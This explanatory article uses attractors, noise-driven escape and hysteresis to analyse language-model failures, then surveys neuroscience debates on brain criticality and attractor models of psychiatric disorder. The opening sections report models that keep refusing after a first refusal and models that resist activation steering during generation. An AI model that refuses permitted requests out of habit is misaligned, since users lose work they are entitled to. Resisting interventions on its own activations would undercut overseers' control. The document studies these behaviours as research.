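# Rigidity and instability in language models: what internal dynamics say about behavioral failures

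## What do rigidity and instability mean in a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers train it to behave in certain ways, such as answering questions, refusing some requests, and staying in character as a helpful assistant. This behavior can fail in two ways that look opposite. A model is rigid when it stays in a pattern that it should leave given the input, and unstable when disturbances that should not matter make it leave a pattern. Both ideas have exact counterparts in dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change over time by a rule, and some researchers hope that this theory can cover both failures.

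One example of rigidity is a model that keeps refusing after it has refused once. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on sequences of related questions and recorded whether the model refused each one. On two question sets built to provoke refusals, a model that had just refused did so again about 90% of the time, while a model that had just answered refused the next question only 30 to 33% of the time. Part of that gap may be due to the questions themselves. Similar questions were placed next to each other, so a model may refuse twice in a row because both questions deserve a refusal. Shuffling the questions weakened the effect, which fits both this explanation and rigidity.

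*Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (Kumar, Flint and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of instability. The researchers had models choose a pronoun for a person, then added a little context that carried no information about that person. The choices shifted strongly, and the gender of a pronoun for someone else became the best predictor of the model's choice. In 19 to 52% of cases, depending on the model, the dependence on context remained after the researchers accounted for its effect on each individual answer.

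The picture of the refusing model as stuck in a deep hole and the pronoun model as resting in a shallow dent may be right, but it combines several separate claims.

### The vocabulary

The state of a system is the set of quantities that describe it at one moment. For a pendulum, these are its angle and speed. For a language model, the state may be its activations (the numbers it computes internally for each token), its context (all the text it has in view) or its recent behavior. Simhi and colleagues use behavior, described very coarsely as whether or not the model refused.

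An attractor is a state or pattern that the system returns to after small disturbances, such as the steady swing of a clock's pendulum. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting states that lead to it, and the barrier is how much disturbance it takes to move the system out of that basin. Noise is a stream of small random disturbances. In the landscape picture, the system is a ball on a surface whose valleys are the attractors. For language models, this picture is an analogy unless someone has measured the surface.

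The image also needs something that moves, and a language model moves in three different processes. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, calls them three clocks:

- **Layers.** A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is a stack of blocks. Each block adds an update to a running vector, the residual stream: x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + f(x(ℓ)), where ℓ counts the blocks. The state is the activations. There is no randomness, and the process stops after 6 to about 100 steps.
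- **Training.** An optimizer changes the model's weights θ a little at a time to reduce a loss L, which scores the model's errors: θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)), with step size η. The state is the weights, and the noise comes from the random choice of training examples.
- **Generation.** The model draws a token at random from its predicted distribution, appends it to the context and runs again. The state is the context. The sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, sets the noise.

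Every generated token requires a full pass through the layers. Training normally ends before the conversation begins, and the resulting weights fix the rules for both the pass through the layers and the conversation. An attractor in one of these three processes therefore implies little about the others. Activations might recover from a disturbance within a single pass while the conversation drifts over fifty turns.

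### A particle in two wells

One small example has nearly everything in it. Put a particle at position q on a surface of height U(q) = (q² − 1)²/4. The surface has two valleys, at q = −1 and q = +1, both at height 0, and a hump at q = 0 of height 1/4. The particle slides downhill at a speed equal to the slope, while random kicks of intensity D jostle it:

dq = −U′(q) dt + √(2D) dW

Here dW is the random kick during the short time dt. Without noise, a particle that starts at −0.1 rolls to −1, and one that starts at +0.1 rolls to +1. So each valley floor is an attractor, and the left basin is everything below 0. The barrier between the valleys has height ΔU = 1/4.

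With noise, the particle eventually crosses the hump. The formula for the mean waiting time goes back to Hendrik Kramers, and *Kramers' law* (Berglund, 2011) reviews its proofs. For weak noise, the time is about 2π/√(U″(bottom)·|U″(top)|) × exp(ΔU/D), where U″ is the curvature of the surface. In this example the curvatures are 2 at the bottom and −1 at the top, so the escape rate is (√2/2π)·exp(−ΔU/D). The mean escape time is about 660 at D = 0.05. Doubling the noise to D = 0.1 cuts it twelvefold, to about 54, while doubling U everywhere and keeping D at 0.05 raises it 74-fold, to about 49,000. Farid simulated 400 such particles at each of several noise levels and recovered a barrier of 0.23 from the escape times, close to the true 0.25.

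An input of strength h adds a term −hq to the surface, which tilts it down to the right. The particle's resting places are then the solutions of q³ − q = h. For negative q, the left-hand side peaks at 2/(3√3), about 0.385, when q = −1/√3. Once h exceeds this value, the left valley and the barrier no longer exist, and the particle rolls to the right even without noise. Weaker inputs lower the barrier without removing it. At h = 0.2, the left valley floor has moved from −1 to about −0.88 and the barrier has dropped from 0.25 to about 0.08. The escape time at D = 0.05 falls from 660 to around 30, though the formula is rough for a barrier that low.

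When the input returns to zero, there are two valleys again, but the particle is now in the right one. It stays there until an input below −0.385 or a chance run of kicks to the left moves it. Two particles under the same input, h = 0, can sit in different valleys because of what happened to them earlier, an effect called hysteresis.

Even this simple valley has more than one kind of stability. *Resilience of dynamical systems* (Krakovská, Kuehn and Longo, 2021) compares more than twenty indicators from ecology and other fields, sorting them by how fast a system returns after a disturbance and how large a disturbance it can take and still return. In the left valley, a small displacement shrinks to about a third in 0.5 units of time. To move the system to the other basin, a sudden push must exceed 1 and a steady tilt must exceed 0.385, while noise at D = 0.05 takes about 660 units of time.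 Doubling U halves the return time, multiplies the escape time under noise by 74 and doubles the critical tilt, but leaves the critical push at 1.

### When a landscape exists

Many systems have attractors but no landscape. In Berglund's setting, the particle moves straight downhill apart from uniform noise. This guarantees detailed balance, which means that in the long run the system moves from A to B as often as from B to A. A system that tends to circulate from A to B to C and back to A violates detailed balance. No assignment of heights can describe it, because every leg of the circle would have to run downhill. Such a system still has a quasipotential, defined as the least forcing noise must supply to drive the system to a given point. The quasipotential gives the exponent in the escape time, but Berglund knew of no rigorous way to use it to derive the factor multiplying the exponential.

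Song, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for this property in language models in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*. They gave GPT-5 Nano a word whose letters, numbered by their place in the alphabet, add up to 100, and had it produce another such word, 20,000 times in all. From the counts, they estimated the probability of moving from each word to every other. For 140 triplets of words, they compared the transitions in one direction around the triplet with those in the other direction, and the two agreed within measurement error. A second agent, which proposed formulas to fit data, made 50,228 transitions among 7,484 formulas. The estimated height differences between formulas correlated at 0.92 with the observed ratios of forward to backward transitions. For these tasks, the landscape can be measured, at least approximately.

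Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, modeled the activations of eight models, sentence by sentence, as drift plus noise. Allowing switches among four regimes raised the explained variance in the next state from 51% to 68%. They interpret the regimes as valleys, by analogy with a particle like the one above. Clusters of states are consistent with this interpretation, but a circulating system can also produce them.

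### Four diagnoses

The formulas give four different accounts of why a model might stay where it should not, or leave where it should stay.

A system in a *deep unwanted attractor* has entered a pattern it should leave, and neither noise nor ordinary input gets it out. Repetition loops, in which a model repeats the same phrase until it reaches its output limit, are the obvious candidate.

The attractor for the intended behavior can be shallow, meaning that it pulls the system back only weakly, so ordinary noise eventually carries the system away. Persona drift, in which a model moves away from its default character during a conversation, might be an example.

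A wanted attractor can be deep but narrow, because depth and width are independent. Making the double well twice as deep and five times narrower, so that the valleys lie at ±0.2, triples the mean escape time at D = 0.05 to about 2,000. But a single push of 0.2 is now enough to escape, compared with 1 in the original well. A model with such an attractor would pass every test with random variation and fail on one odd input.

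*Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026) draws the same distinction for networks that solve Sudoku puzzles by applying one block repeatedly. Broad attractors are easy to reach from many starting states, and deep ones are stable once reached. On some puzzles, the correct solution was an attractor with a narrow or weak basin. The likely remedy for those puzzles was to restart from new random states, and to iterate further once a run had entered the basin.

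When h is above 0.385, the double well has only one resting place, which moves as h changes. Such a system has no competing attractor, so if it settles in a bad state, the input caused that. The pronoun result could be an example, because the models may settle quite firmly on an answer that depends on the wrong words. If so, deepening the valleys would be a poor fix, since it would also make the models less sensitive to the words that matter.

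A system can also lose a stable state that moves with its input. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011), a paper on climate, separates three causes of sudden change: noise, an input that removes the stable state, and an input that changes too fast for the system to keep up. The double well also shows the third. If the whole surface slides to the right at speed r, a particle in the right valley lags behind, toward the hump. In a frame that moves with the surface, the lag acts exactly like a tilt of strength r to the left, so the particle leaves the valley once r exceeds 0.385. It would have stayed in the valley if the surface had moved the same distance slowly enough.

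### Tests that tell them apart

Each diagnosis predicts a different set of results on five tests.

| Diagnosis | After a small disturbance | Dose needed to move it | More noise | Identical runs | Same latest input, different history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep unwanted attractor | Fast return to the bad pattern | Large | Little effect until the noise is strong | Agree once inside | Different outcomes |
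| Shallow wanted attractor | Slow return | Small | Many more exits | Disagree | Differences fade |
| Deep, narrow wanted attractor | Fast return | Small, with a sharp threshold | Little effect | Agree | Different outcomes after a crossing |
| State that follows the input | Return only when the disturbance ends | No threshold, a graded response | Little effect | Agree | Same outcome |

Something like a return to the region of real activations occurs within a model's layers. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) compares activations from real text with synthetic ones that have similar statistics. Real activations grew moderately in length from layer to layer. The synthetic ones often shrank at first, but after more layers they grew at nearly the normal rate, as if the model had moved them into the region where real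 activations lie. The paper also reports a zone between pairs of real activations where the layers push nearby points apart, a kind of barrier that synthetic pairs lacked. These findings concern a return to the region of ordinary text, which also contains wrong answers that look ordinary.

Returns in generated text are much rarer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models toward an unrelated topic by altering their activations as they ran. In 3.8% of responses, Llama-3.3-70B broke off, started again and gave a better answer with the steering still on. Four smaller models did so in less than 1% of responses. These figures include only explicit restarts ("wait, that's not right"), so counting recoveries without one would raise them.

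Because conversations end, the practical measure is the smallest disturbance from which a system fails to return within a set time, as defined in *How to find simple nonlocal stability and resilience measures* (2017). *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) came close to measuring this. The experiments fed gpt-4o-mini its own output for 30 steps and inserted foreign text during the run. About 40 tokens of it was enough for half of the runs to end in a different cluster of texts from their undisturbed counterparts.

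Lasting change took far more foreign text. With memory limited to the last 12,000 characters, 400 tokens moved only 36% of runs out of their starting cluster permanently. With the full history in context, the share passed 50% at about 400 tokens and reached 75 to 80% by 1,500. The same model's barrier therefore differs with the memory rule. Some of the apparent recovery under limited memory also occurred because the foreign text had dropped out of the context, not because the run had returned to an attractor.

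*Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) finds that as a prompt repeats an asserted answer more often, the internal signal that separates the candidate answers settles at a limit that depends on the question and the model. With enough repetition, the prediction inevitably flips for some questions, but for others it never does. In the double well, this would correspond to a tilt h that rises toward a ceiling, and the state would flip only if that ceiling were above 0.385.

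In Kaplanski's loops, two undisturbed runs of the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. A disturbance's effect is what remains after subtracting this rate, called the stochastic floor. Even 400 tokens of foreign text added only about 32 percentage points to it.

At temperature 0, the noise floor, meaning the variation between identical reruns, is close to zero. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that for three hosted models on a test of tool calls, between 0.7% and 2.7% of items ever changed outcome across identical reruns. Harmless rewording of the prompts moved scores far more, by a factor of about 58 for one small Llama model. When results agree across reruns but differ across rewordings, this suggests a narrow attractor or a state that follows the input. A shallow attractor is also possible, because a test without noise can't reveal one. To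 detect it, the reruns have to use the temperature at which people actually run the model.

The cleanest way to test how a conversation's history affects a model's response is to keep the latest input fixed and vary only what came before it. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) did this in a 200-session experiment that presented the same questions in the same order, either all in one conversation or each in a new one. Applying this design to the refusal streaks in Simhi and colleagues' work would separate the effect of past refusals from the effect of similarity between neighboring questions.

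A related test is to reverse a change and see whether the original behavior returns, though the result is harder to interpret. In *Layered Mutability* (2026), an agent received a new two-sentence description of itself, accumulated 50 items of memory under it, and then had the old description restored. Its responses did not return to the baseline. Hysteresis would explain this if the memories preserved the effect of the new description. But the new description alone had already changed most of the wording of the responses, so almost any difference in context might have kept them from returning to the baseline. Measuring changes in meaning or behavior would be a better test of hysteresis than counting changed characters.

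History tests are also harder to interpret in language models because the transcript is part of the model's input. A model whose behavior depends on history may be sitting in a basin, or it may just be following an input that includes forty earlier turns. Wiping the transcript shows that the behavior depended on the text, but both explanations predict this. To distinguish them, researchers have to edit the transcript gradually and then reverse the edits, checking whether behavior changes gradually or jumps, and whether it jumps back at the same point.

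### Flat minima are something else

An older landscape in machine learning is the training loss as a function of the weights, and researchers have long thought that flat minima of this loss go with robust models. *Understanding Flatness in Generative Models* (2025) defines a minimum θ* as Δ-flat if the loss stays at its minimum value for every change to the weights of size up to Δ, and rises for some larger change. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) measures flatness by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) connects flatness with tolerance to errors in the weights. The link to robustness against hostile inputs is less settled. *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (2025) reports that some training methods produce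 flatter models under mild attacks, and raises the question of whether flatter models are always more robust.

The loss landscape is distinct from the behavioral landscape. If the loss is flat, the weights can be changed without much harm, whereas a flat behavioral landscape has a shallow attractor or none, so little or nothing pulls the behavior back.

The double well shows how much the two can differ. Suppose training adjusts a single weight a that multiplies the whole surface, so that the particle moves on aU(q), and the loss depends only on where a noiseless particle comes to rest after starting on the left. Every positive a gives the same answer, −1, so the loss is flat in a. But with noise at D = 0.05, the particle stays in the left well for about 660 units of time when a = 1 and about 49,000 when a = 2.

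### Where the picture stops fitting

Attractors describe a system's long-run behavior, but a pass through the layers ends after at most a hundred or so steps, each with its own weights. Farid concludes that when layers are the time steps, one has to replace attractors and long-run rates of separation with versions defined over a finite number of steps. For example, one can test whether the layers halved a particular disturbance between block 10 and block 20, but it is usually too strong to say that the activations have converged.

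Generation, by contrast, can go on for a long time, but each new token lengthens the context, so the full state never returns to an earlier one.

A commenter in an online discussion raised a related objection to the idea of a random walk through a landscape. The model computes a new distribution over next tokens at every step. If that distribution is the landscape, then the landscape itself changes, and it is unclear what is walking or what it is walking through.

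The objection succeeds against that use of the word, but it has less force if the state is the whole context. The weights then fix one rule that assigns a next-token distribution to every possible context, and during a conversation only the context changes, not the rule. In the double-well picture, each step of the particle also alters the tilt h, so the state has to include both position and tilt. Because the whole context keeps growing, any attractor can exist only in some summary of it, such as the last few tokens, the topic, or whether the model refused. Farid makes the same point about loops, which are loops only in the recent tokens. The same conversation may therefore have settled under one summary but not under another.

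The best evidence for a real landscape comes from a setting that avoids this difficulty. Song and colleagues' agents carried forward only a single word or formula, so they could return to exactly the same state, and often did. In the word task, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up alternating between "ATTITUDE" and "DISCIPLINE". A chat model with a growing transcript has no repeated states to count, and the height of a barrier depends on which summary the researcher chose.

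## What goes wrong in brains that are too stable or too unstable?

Neuroscientists asked whether a system could be too stable or too unstable long before anyone asked this about language models. Their answers draw on three ideas that are often confused. Criticality concerns how far activity spreads from one neuron to the next, metastability how long a pattern of activity lasts, and attractor models of psychiatric disorder how hard it is to push a network out of a pattern. A brain could be normal in one of these respects and abnormal in another.

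### Branching and avalanches

Neurons communicate by spikes, brief electrical pulses that make other neurons more or less likely to fire. The branching ratio m is the average number of neurons that one active neuron sets off. A single spike triggers m more on average, those trigger m² in the next step, and so on. For m below 1, the expected total is

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m)

Neuroscientists call the whole cascade an avalanche. Its mean size is 10 at m = 0.9 and 100 at m = 0.99. At m = 1, the critical point, the mean size is infinite, although each avalanche still dies out eventually. Above 1, some avalanches never die out, and activity grows until there are no more neurons to recruit. The critical brain hypothesis holds that brains operate at or near m = 1.

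Avalanche sizes vary widely around the mean. Suppose the number of neurons that each spike sets off follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of independent rare events. The probability of a large avalanche of size s is then roughly proportional to s^(−3/2) · exp(−s/c), where the cutoff c is about 2/(1 − m)². Well below the cutoff, only the first factor matters, and the probability follows a power law. An avalanche four times as large is one-eighth as likely, whatever the starting size, so no size is typical. The cutoff is about 200 at m = 0.9 but 5,000 at m = 0.98. An experiment that never records avalanches in the thousands would therefore have trouble telling m = 0.98 from m = 1 by the distribution of sizes.

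John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz reported such a power law in 2003. *Wilson–Cowan Equations for Neocortical Dynamics* describes how they placed cultures and slices of rat cortex on an 8×8 grid of electrodes to record local field potentials, the summed signals of many nearby neurons. The cultures produced bursts of activity on their own, while the slices stayed silent until the researchers stimulated them with drugs. They defined an avalanche as any unbroken run of active time bins between two silent ones.

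The sizes followed a power law with an exponent of about 3/2, and the durations appeared to follow one with an exponent of 2. According to *Subsampled Directed-Percolation Models Explain Scaling Relations Experimentally Observed in the Brain*, both values fit a branching process at its critical point. Beggs and Plenz also estimated the branching ratio directly by comparing the numbers of active electrodes in consecutive bins, and got a value close to 1.

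### What a brain would gain near the critical point

A network that receives h outside spikes per time step settles at an average activity of h/(1 − m), so at m = 0.98 it amplifies weak input fifty times. In *Between Perfectly Critical and Fully Irregular*, Wilting and Priesemann (2019) calculated this for a model of 10,000 neurons that matched a recording from a cat's visual cortex. To keep the neurons firing at the observed rate, the model needed 290 outside spikes per 4-millisecond step at m = 0, 5.8 at m = 0.98 and 0.029 at m = 0.9999.

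Networks near the critical point are claimed to have a wider dynamic range, the span of input strengths that a network can distinguish by its response, because they amplify weak input. Weak inputs leave almost no trace in a network far below the critical point, while far above it even a weak input activates the whole network, so strong and weak inputs look alike. *Addressing skepticism of the critical brain hypothesis* (Beggs, 2022) makes the same argument for information transmission: signals die out below the critical point and saturate the network above it, so the most information gets through in between. The paper cites models and experiments that agree with both claims.

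The more a network amplifies its input, the longer it takes to settle. A disturbance fades with a time constant of −Δt/ln m, where Δt is the length of a step. With 4-millisecond steps, the time constant is about 200 milliseconds at m = 0.98 and 4 seconds at m = 0.999. The closer a network is to the critical point, the longer old input lingers and mixes with new input. This helps short-term memory but is a disadvantage when the world is changing quickly.

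Critics also doubt that the peak is always there. Jonathan Touboul and Alain Destexhe simulated the Brunel model, a well-known network of spiking neurons, and found that its information capacity rose in a step, without peaking, at the transition between two kinds of activity. Beggs replies that the model does have a peak in information transmission near the transition, but only if random input doesn't drive it too strongly. In *A Critical Assessment of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis*, Sipling, Zhang and Di Ventra (2026) raise the more basic objection that a brain may only need to process information well enough, and past that point saving energy could matter more than reaching an optimum.

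### Is the cortex critical?

Power laws are easy to produce without criticality, so researchers began to test whether the exponents were related as theory predicts. If the sizes of neuronal avalanches follow a power law with exponent τ and their durations one with exponent α, and the average size grows with duration T as T^γ, then a critical system should satisfy (α − 1)/(τ − 1) = γ. The values from Beggs and Plenz imply a γ of 2. In a data set that Beggs plots, γ is 1.34. Either that network was not a simple critical branching process or the recording distorted the exponent.

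Destexhe and Touboul (2021), in *Is There Sufficient Evidence for Criticality in Cortical Systems?*, applied a published version of this test to simulations of two non-critical systems, the Brunel model and a random process in which firing rates drifted up and down with no network behind them. All 32,000 avalanche distributions passed the check for a power law, and the exponents also satisfied the relation for a range of cutoffs. The study that introduced this version had never tried it on a non-critical system.

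Beggs accepts that random processes can imitate many signs of criticality, but replies that these processes produce the signs without interacting neurons, process no information, and lack the long-range correlations in time that living networks show. This is a good answer to a model without connections, but Sipling and colleagues have a rival explanation in which the neurons do interact. Firing uses up resources, such as the chemical fuel ATP and the packets of transmitter at the synapses, and these recover slowly. The level of resources therefore depends on recent activity, and this memory alone can correlate the activity of distant neurons.

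In simulations that Sipling and colleagues describe, power laws appeared over a broad range of resource timescales, from about 25 to 82 in the model's units. Activity was minimal below this range and perpetual above it. If the brain works this way, it doesn't have to be tuned to a precise point. They propose testing the two accounts by slowing ATP production in a culture step by step. If the culture is near a critical point, the power law should soon give way to an exponential decline, but under the resource account it should persist.

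The existing experiments don't settle which explanation is right. When researchers deprived animals of sight in one eye, the power laws in the visual cortex broke down and came back over about a day. Beggs cites such recoveries as evidence that the brain actively returns to criticality. Sipling and colleagues answer that depleted resources would also take time to build up again.

Recording from few neurons causes a different error. The usual method estimates m by comparing activity in one step with activity in the next, but the electrodes miss most of the neurons that a recorded spike sets off, so the estimate is far too low. In Wilting and Priesemann's simulation with a true m of 0.98, this method gave 0.21 from 50 neurons and 0.002 from one. Their own method measures how well activity predicts later activity at many delays. At a delay of k steps, the strength of this relation is b·m^k.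 Missing neurons reduce b but don't change m, so the rate at which the strength declines with k still gives the correct m.

Wilting and Priesemann used this method on recordings from monkey prefrontal cortex, cat visual cortex and rat hippocampus. Their estimates of m ranged from 0.963 to 0.998, with a median of 0.98. This range corresponds to mean avalanches of 27 to 500 spikes. They conclude that the cortex is slightly subcritical, in a regime they call reverberating. Activity declined with delay as their model predicts in 14 of 21 experiments, and the other seven need a different description.

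In *Arousal-informed neuronal avalanches operate near criticality*, Stefens, Rajpal and colleagues (2026) recorded thousands of neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice and separated avalanches that overlapped in time. They found several subnetworks at different distances from the critical point. The subnetworks linked to arousal were the closest. They attribute subcritical estimates to narrow recordings. Correcting for unseen neurons would not fix this problem, because the correction assumes a single m for the whole network.

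Carcamo and Lynn (2026) report in *Emergence of criticality in models of real neurons* that models fitted to recordings move toward critical points as the number of neurons grows, without any tuning. In their view, this explains how models can be near-critical without finely adjusted parameters. The result also weakens the evidence from fitted models that the brain regulates itself to stay near a critical point, since a model may end up near one for reasons that have little to do with such regulation.

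Researchers still disagree about whether the healthy brain tunes itself to criticality. In *Is criticality a unified set-point of brain function?*, a 2025 review, Keith Hengen and Woodrow Shew propose that development, learning and other processes tune it toward that state. The Transmitter (2025) describes criticality in their view as a homeostatic set point, a target that the brain keeps returning to, as the body does with its temperature. In WashU's *A unified theory of the mind*, Hengen calls criticality "the optimal computational state of the brain." Sipling and colleagues consider a broad phase with slow memory more plausible. In *Exploring the role of criticality in neural systems*, Erdi and Ribeiro (2026) introduce a collection of eight new articles and call the idea continuously debated. One article in the collection shows that routine steps such as sorting the data into time bins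 can heavily distort the exponents.

The recordings support a branching ratio (m) close to 1 much better than one equal to 1, and much of the remaining dispute is about how close m must be for a network to count as critical. A network outside this range fails in ways that don't quite match rigidity and instability. When m is far below 1, disturbances die out quickly, but so does the input the network should respond to. When m is above 1, tiny disturbances spread everywhere. Neither condition means the network is stuck in a particular pattern, because the branching ratio doesn't distinguish one pattern from another.

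### Metastability and the wagging fingers

The best-known model of metastability began with experiments on finger movement. In the 1980s, Scott Kelso asked people to move one finger of each hand from side to side in parallel, like windshield wipers, and gradually speed up. At a certain speed, the fingers switched to mirror-image movement, with both moving toward the middle of the body and then both moving away from it.

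Hermann Haken, Kelso and Herbert Bunz described this with a single variable φ, the phase difference, which is how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. Mirror-image movement is φ = 0 and parallel movement is φ = 180°. In a later, slightly extended form, the model is

dφ/dt = Δω − a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Here a and b are the strengths of two kinds of coupling between the fingers, and Δω is the difference between their natural speeds. Moving faster lowers b relative to a.

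For two identical fingers, Δω is zero and the model has a true landscape, with height −a cos φ − b cos 2φ. The landscape always has a valley at 0°, and it has a second one at 180° when b is greater than a/4. The second valley's curvature is 4b − a, which shrinks as the fingers speed up, so the valley flattens and disturbances take longer to fade. At b = a/4 the valley vanishes and the fingers have to switch to 0°. Slowing down restores the valley at 180°, but the fingers stay at 0°, which is another case of hysteresis.

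So far the model has only ordinary attractors. Metastability in Kelso's sense appears when the two parts differ enough. In fast movement, with b = 0 and a = 1, the fingers can settle only where sin φ = Δω, which is impossible once Δω exceeds 1. At Δω = 1.05, the phase difference keeps increasing, but very slowly near 90°, where the fingers could still settle at Δω = 1. One full cycle takes about 19.6 units of time, compared with 6.0 for uncoupled fingers. The pair spends 77% of that time between 45° and 135°, compared with 25% for an uncoupled pair.

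An observer would see the two parts lock together, break apart and lock together again, even though the system has no attractor and no noise. Kelso and others take this as a model for brain regions that have to cooperate while doing their own work.

*Psychiatric Illnesses as Disorders of Network Dynamics* (Durstewitz, Huys and Koppe, 2018) uses "metastable" differently, for a system that noise moves between attractors. Without the noise, such a system would stay in one attractor forever, while the coupled fingers in the example would behave almost the same. Timing can also distinguish the two, because the noise-driven system switches at very irregular intervals, while the fingers slow down for the same length of time in every cycle.

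### The imaging measure

Brain imaging has a third usage. Researchers treat the signal from each of N brain regions as an oscillation, with a phase θⱼ(t) for region j that gives its position in its cycle at time t. They then compute the Kuramoto order parameter, named after the physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto:

R(t) = |(1/N) Σⱼ exp(iθⱼ(t))|

Each region contributes an arrow of length 1 that points in the direction of its phase, and R is the length of the average arrow. R is 1 when all the regions have the same phase and close to 0 when their phases are spread evenly. Imaging studies measure metastability as the standard deviation of R(t) over the recording, so it's high when the brain's synchrony varies a lot.

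This number doesn't measure how long any state lasts. If R is 0.8 half the time and 0.2 the other half, its standard deviation is 0.3 whether R switches every second or every ten minutes, because the order of the time points doesn't affect the standard deviation. A brain that stayed at R = 0.8 for the whole recording would score zero, even if that state ended a minute after the scan.

The measure can also fail to detect a change of state. Suppose three of four regions are in phase and the fourth is in exactly the opposite phase, so R is 0.5. If a different region then becomes the one in opposite phase, the pattern has changed but R is still 0.5.

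Regions can also score high without interacting. If two regions oscillate at different speeds and don't affect each other, R still sweeps between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.31. For 90 regions with independent random phases, the standard deviation is about 0.05. A score is therefore informative about the brain only when compared with the score for the same number of unconnected regions.

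Criticality and metastability are separate properties under any of the definitions of metastability. A particle in the double well with weak noise stays in one well for hundreds of units of time and then leaves, but nothing branches or spreads. A branching process at m = 1 is critical, but it has no set of distinct patterns to stay in. The two properties can occur together, since in models of coupled oscillators R fluctuates most near the coupling strength at which synchrony begins. Some researchers would extend the idea of criticality to small systems like the finger model. In *Two views of the brain are reconciled by a unifying principle*, Fosque, Shew and colleagues (2025) look for criticality at bifurcations, the points where attractors appear or vanish. The two properties are still separate in this broader sense, because two identical fingers with b slightly above a/4 would be near a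 bifurcation but, without noise, would never leave their valley.

### Basins that are too deep or too shallow

Only the attractor models treat being stuck and being easily dislodged as opposite errors of one mechanism. *An attractor hypothesis of obsessive–compulsive disorder* (Rolls, Loh and Deco, 2008) proposes that some networks in the cortex have basins that are too deep in people with this disorder. In the model, the network enters a state that stands for a thought or an action and then can't get out. People with the disorder have unwanted thoughts that keep coming back, often about contamination or danger, and perform rituals such as washing or checking.

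The attractors come from neurons that excite one another. Once a brief input has made a group of strongly connected neurons fire, their mutual excitation keeps them firing after the input ends, and this is a standard account of short-term memory. For networks with symmetric connections, John Hopfield showed that such states are the low points of an energy

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼ (yᵢ − ȳ)(yⱼ − ȳ)

where wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between neurons i and j, yᵢ is a neuron's firing rate and ȳ is the average rate. Stronger connections within the group, or faster firing, make the low point deeper. Real cortex doesn't have symmetric connections, so Rolls and colleagues use the landscape as an aid to thought and measure stability by simulation.

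Their network had 400 excitatory and 100 inhibitory neurons. Two groups of 40 excitatory neurons each had strong internal connections, so each group could hold one memory. In the network's resting state, excitatory neurons fired about three times a second, compared with about 30 in an active memory group. Noise came from the random timing of the spikes. Each run lasted three seconds. The researchers either cued one group for half a second or gave no cue, then checked whether the group was firing fast during the last second.

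They varied the currents through three types of receptor. NMDA and AMPA receptors respond to glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter, and GABA receptors carry inhibition. In the normal network, the memory survived in about 88% of the runs with a cue. Raising the NMDA currents by just 3% increased this to 98%. If escapes happen at a constant rate, the drop in failures from 12% to 2% means the memory typically lasts about six times as long. As in the double well, a small change in the network has a large effect on how long the state lasts.

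Rolls (2021), in *Attractor cortical neurodynamics, schizophrenia, and depression*, models schizophrenia by making the opposite changes to the same kind of network. In this model, reducing the NMDA currents by 4.5% makes the memory state shallow. The table combines the results for the two disorders.

| Change in receptor currents | Effect in the simulated network |
|---|---|
| NMDA +3% | Memory survives in 98% of runs instead of 88%; the resting state jumps to high activity more often |
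| AMPA +10% | Same direction as NMDA +3% |
| GABA +10% | Memory less stable, resting state more stable |
| NMDA +3% and GABA +10% | Memory back at about 88%; resting state more stable than normal |
| NMDA −4.5% | Memory often fades |
| GABA −9% | Resting state often jumps to high activity with no cue |
| NMDA −4.5% and GABA −9% | Both states unstable; the network wanders among them |

A second set of simulations in the model of obsessive-compulsive disorder tested distraction by stimulating one group with increasing strength while the other held a memory. When NMDA currents were 5% stronger, it took a stronger distractor to dislodge the memory. In the double well, this corresponds to a larger critical push, alongside the longer waiting time.

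The same increase in NMDA currents that stabilized the memory also made the resting state less stable. In the normal network, about 10% of the runs without a cue ended in high activity. With NMDA currents up by 3%, between 22 and 25% did. Rolls and colleagues connect this with obsessions that arise unprompted. The high-activity state has become too easy to enter and too hard to leave, at the expense of the resting state, so neither "too stable" nor "too unstable" describes the model network as a whole.

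Rolls attributes different symptoms of schizophrenia to different shallow states. Shallow memory states in the prefrontal cortex would cause poor attention and distractibility. In the temporal lobe, they would let thoughts slide into loosely related ones. A shallow resting state would let activity start without outside input, which might be experienced as a hallucination. The effects of weaker excitation and weaker inhibition did not cancel out. In a 60-second run with both reduced, the network drifted back and forth between rest and the two memories.

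The memory state is more stable than normal in the model of one disorder and less stable in the model of the other, but the resting state is less stable than normal in both. A network that becomes active spontaneously could therefore model either disorder. To tell which, one would have to check whether the activity persists and how strong a distractor it takes to end it.

### The smallest network that switches

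Durstewitz and colleagues show the effect of noise with only two units, each of which excites itself and inhibits the other. The update rule for unit 1 is

x₁(t) = 0.5·x₁(t−1) + 0.36·φ(x₁(t−1)) − 0.36·φ(x₂(t−1))

where φ(x) is x + 0.5 when that is positive and zero otherwise. The rule for unit 2 is the same with the roles exchanged. Solving for points that don't change gives two attractors, one with x₁ at about 1.29 and x₂ at −1.29, and one with the values swapped. Between them, at zero, lies a point from which any difference between the units grows by 22% per step. The line x₁ = x₂ separates the two basins.

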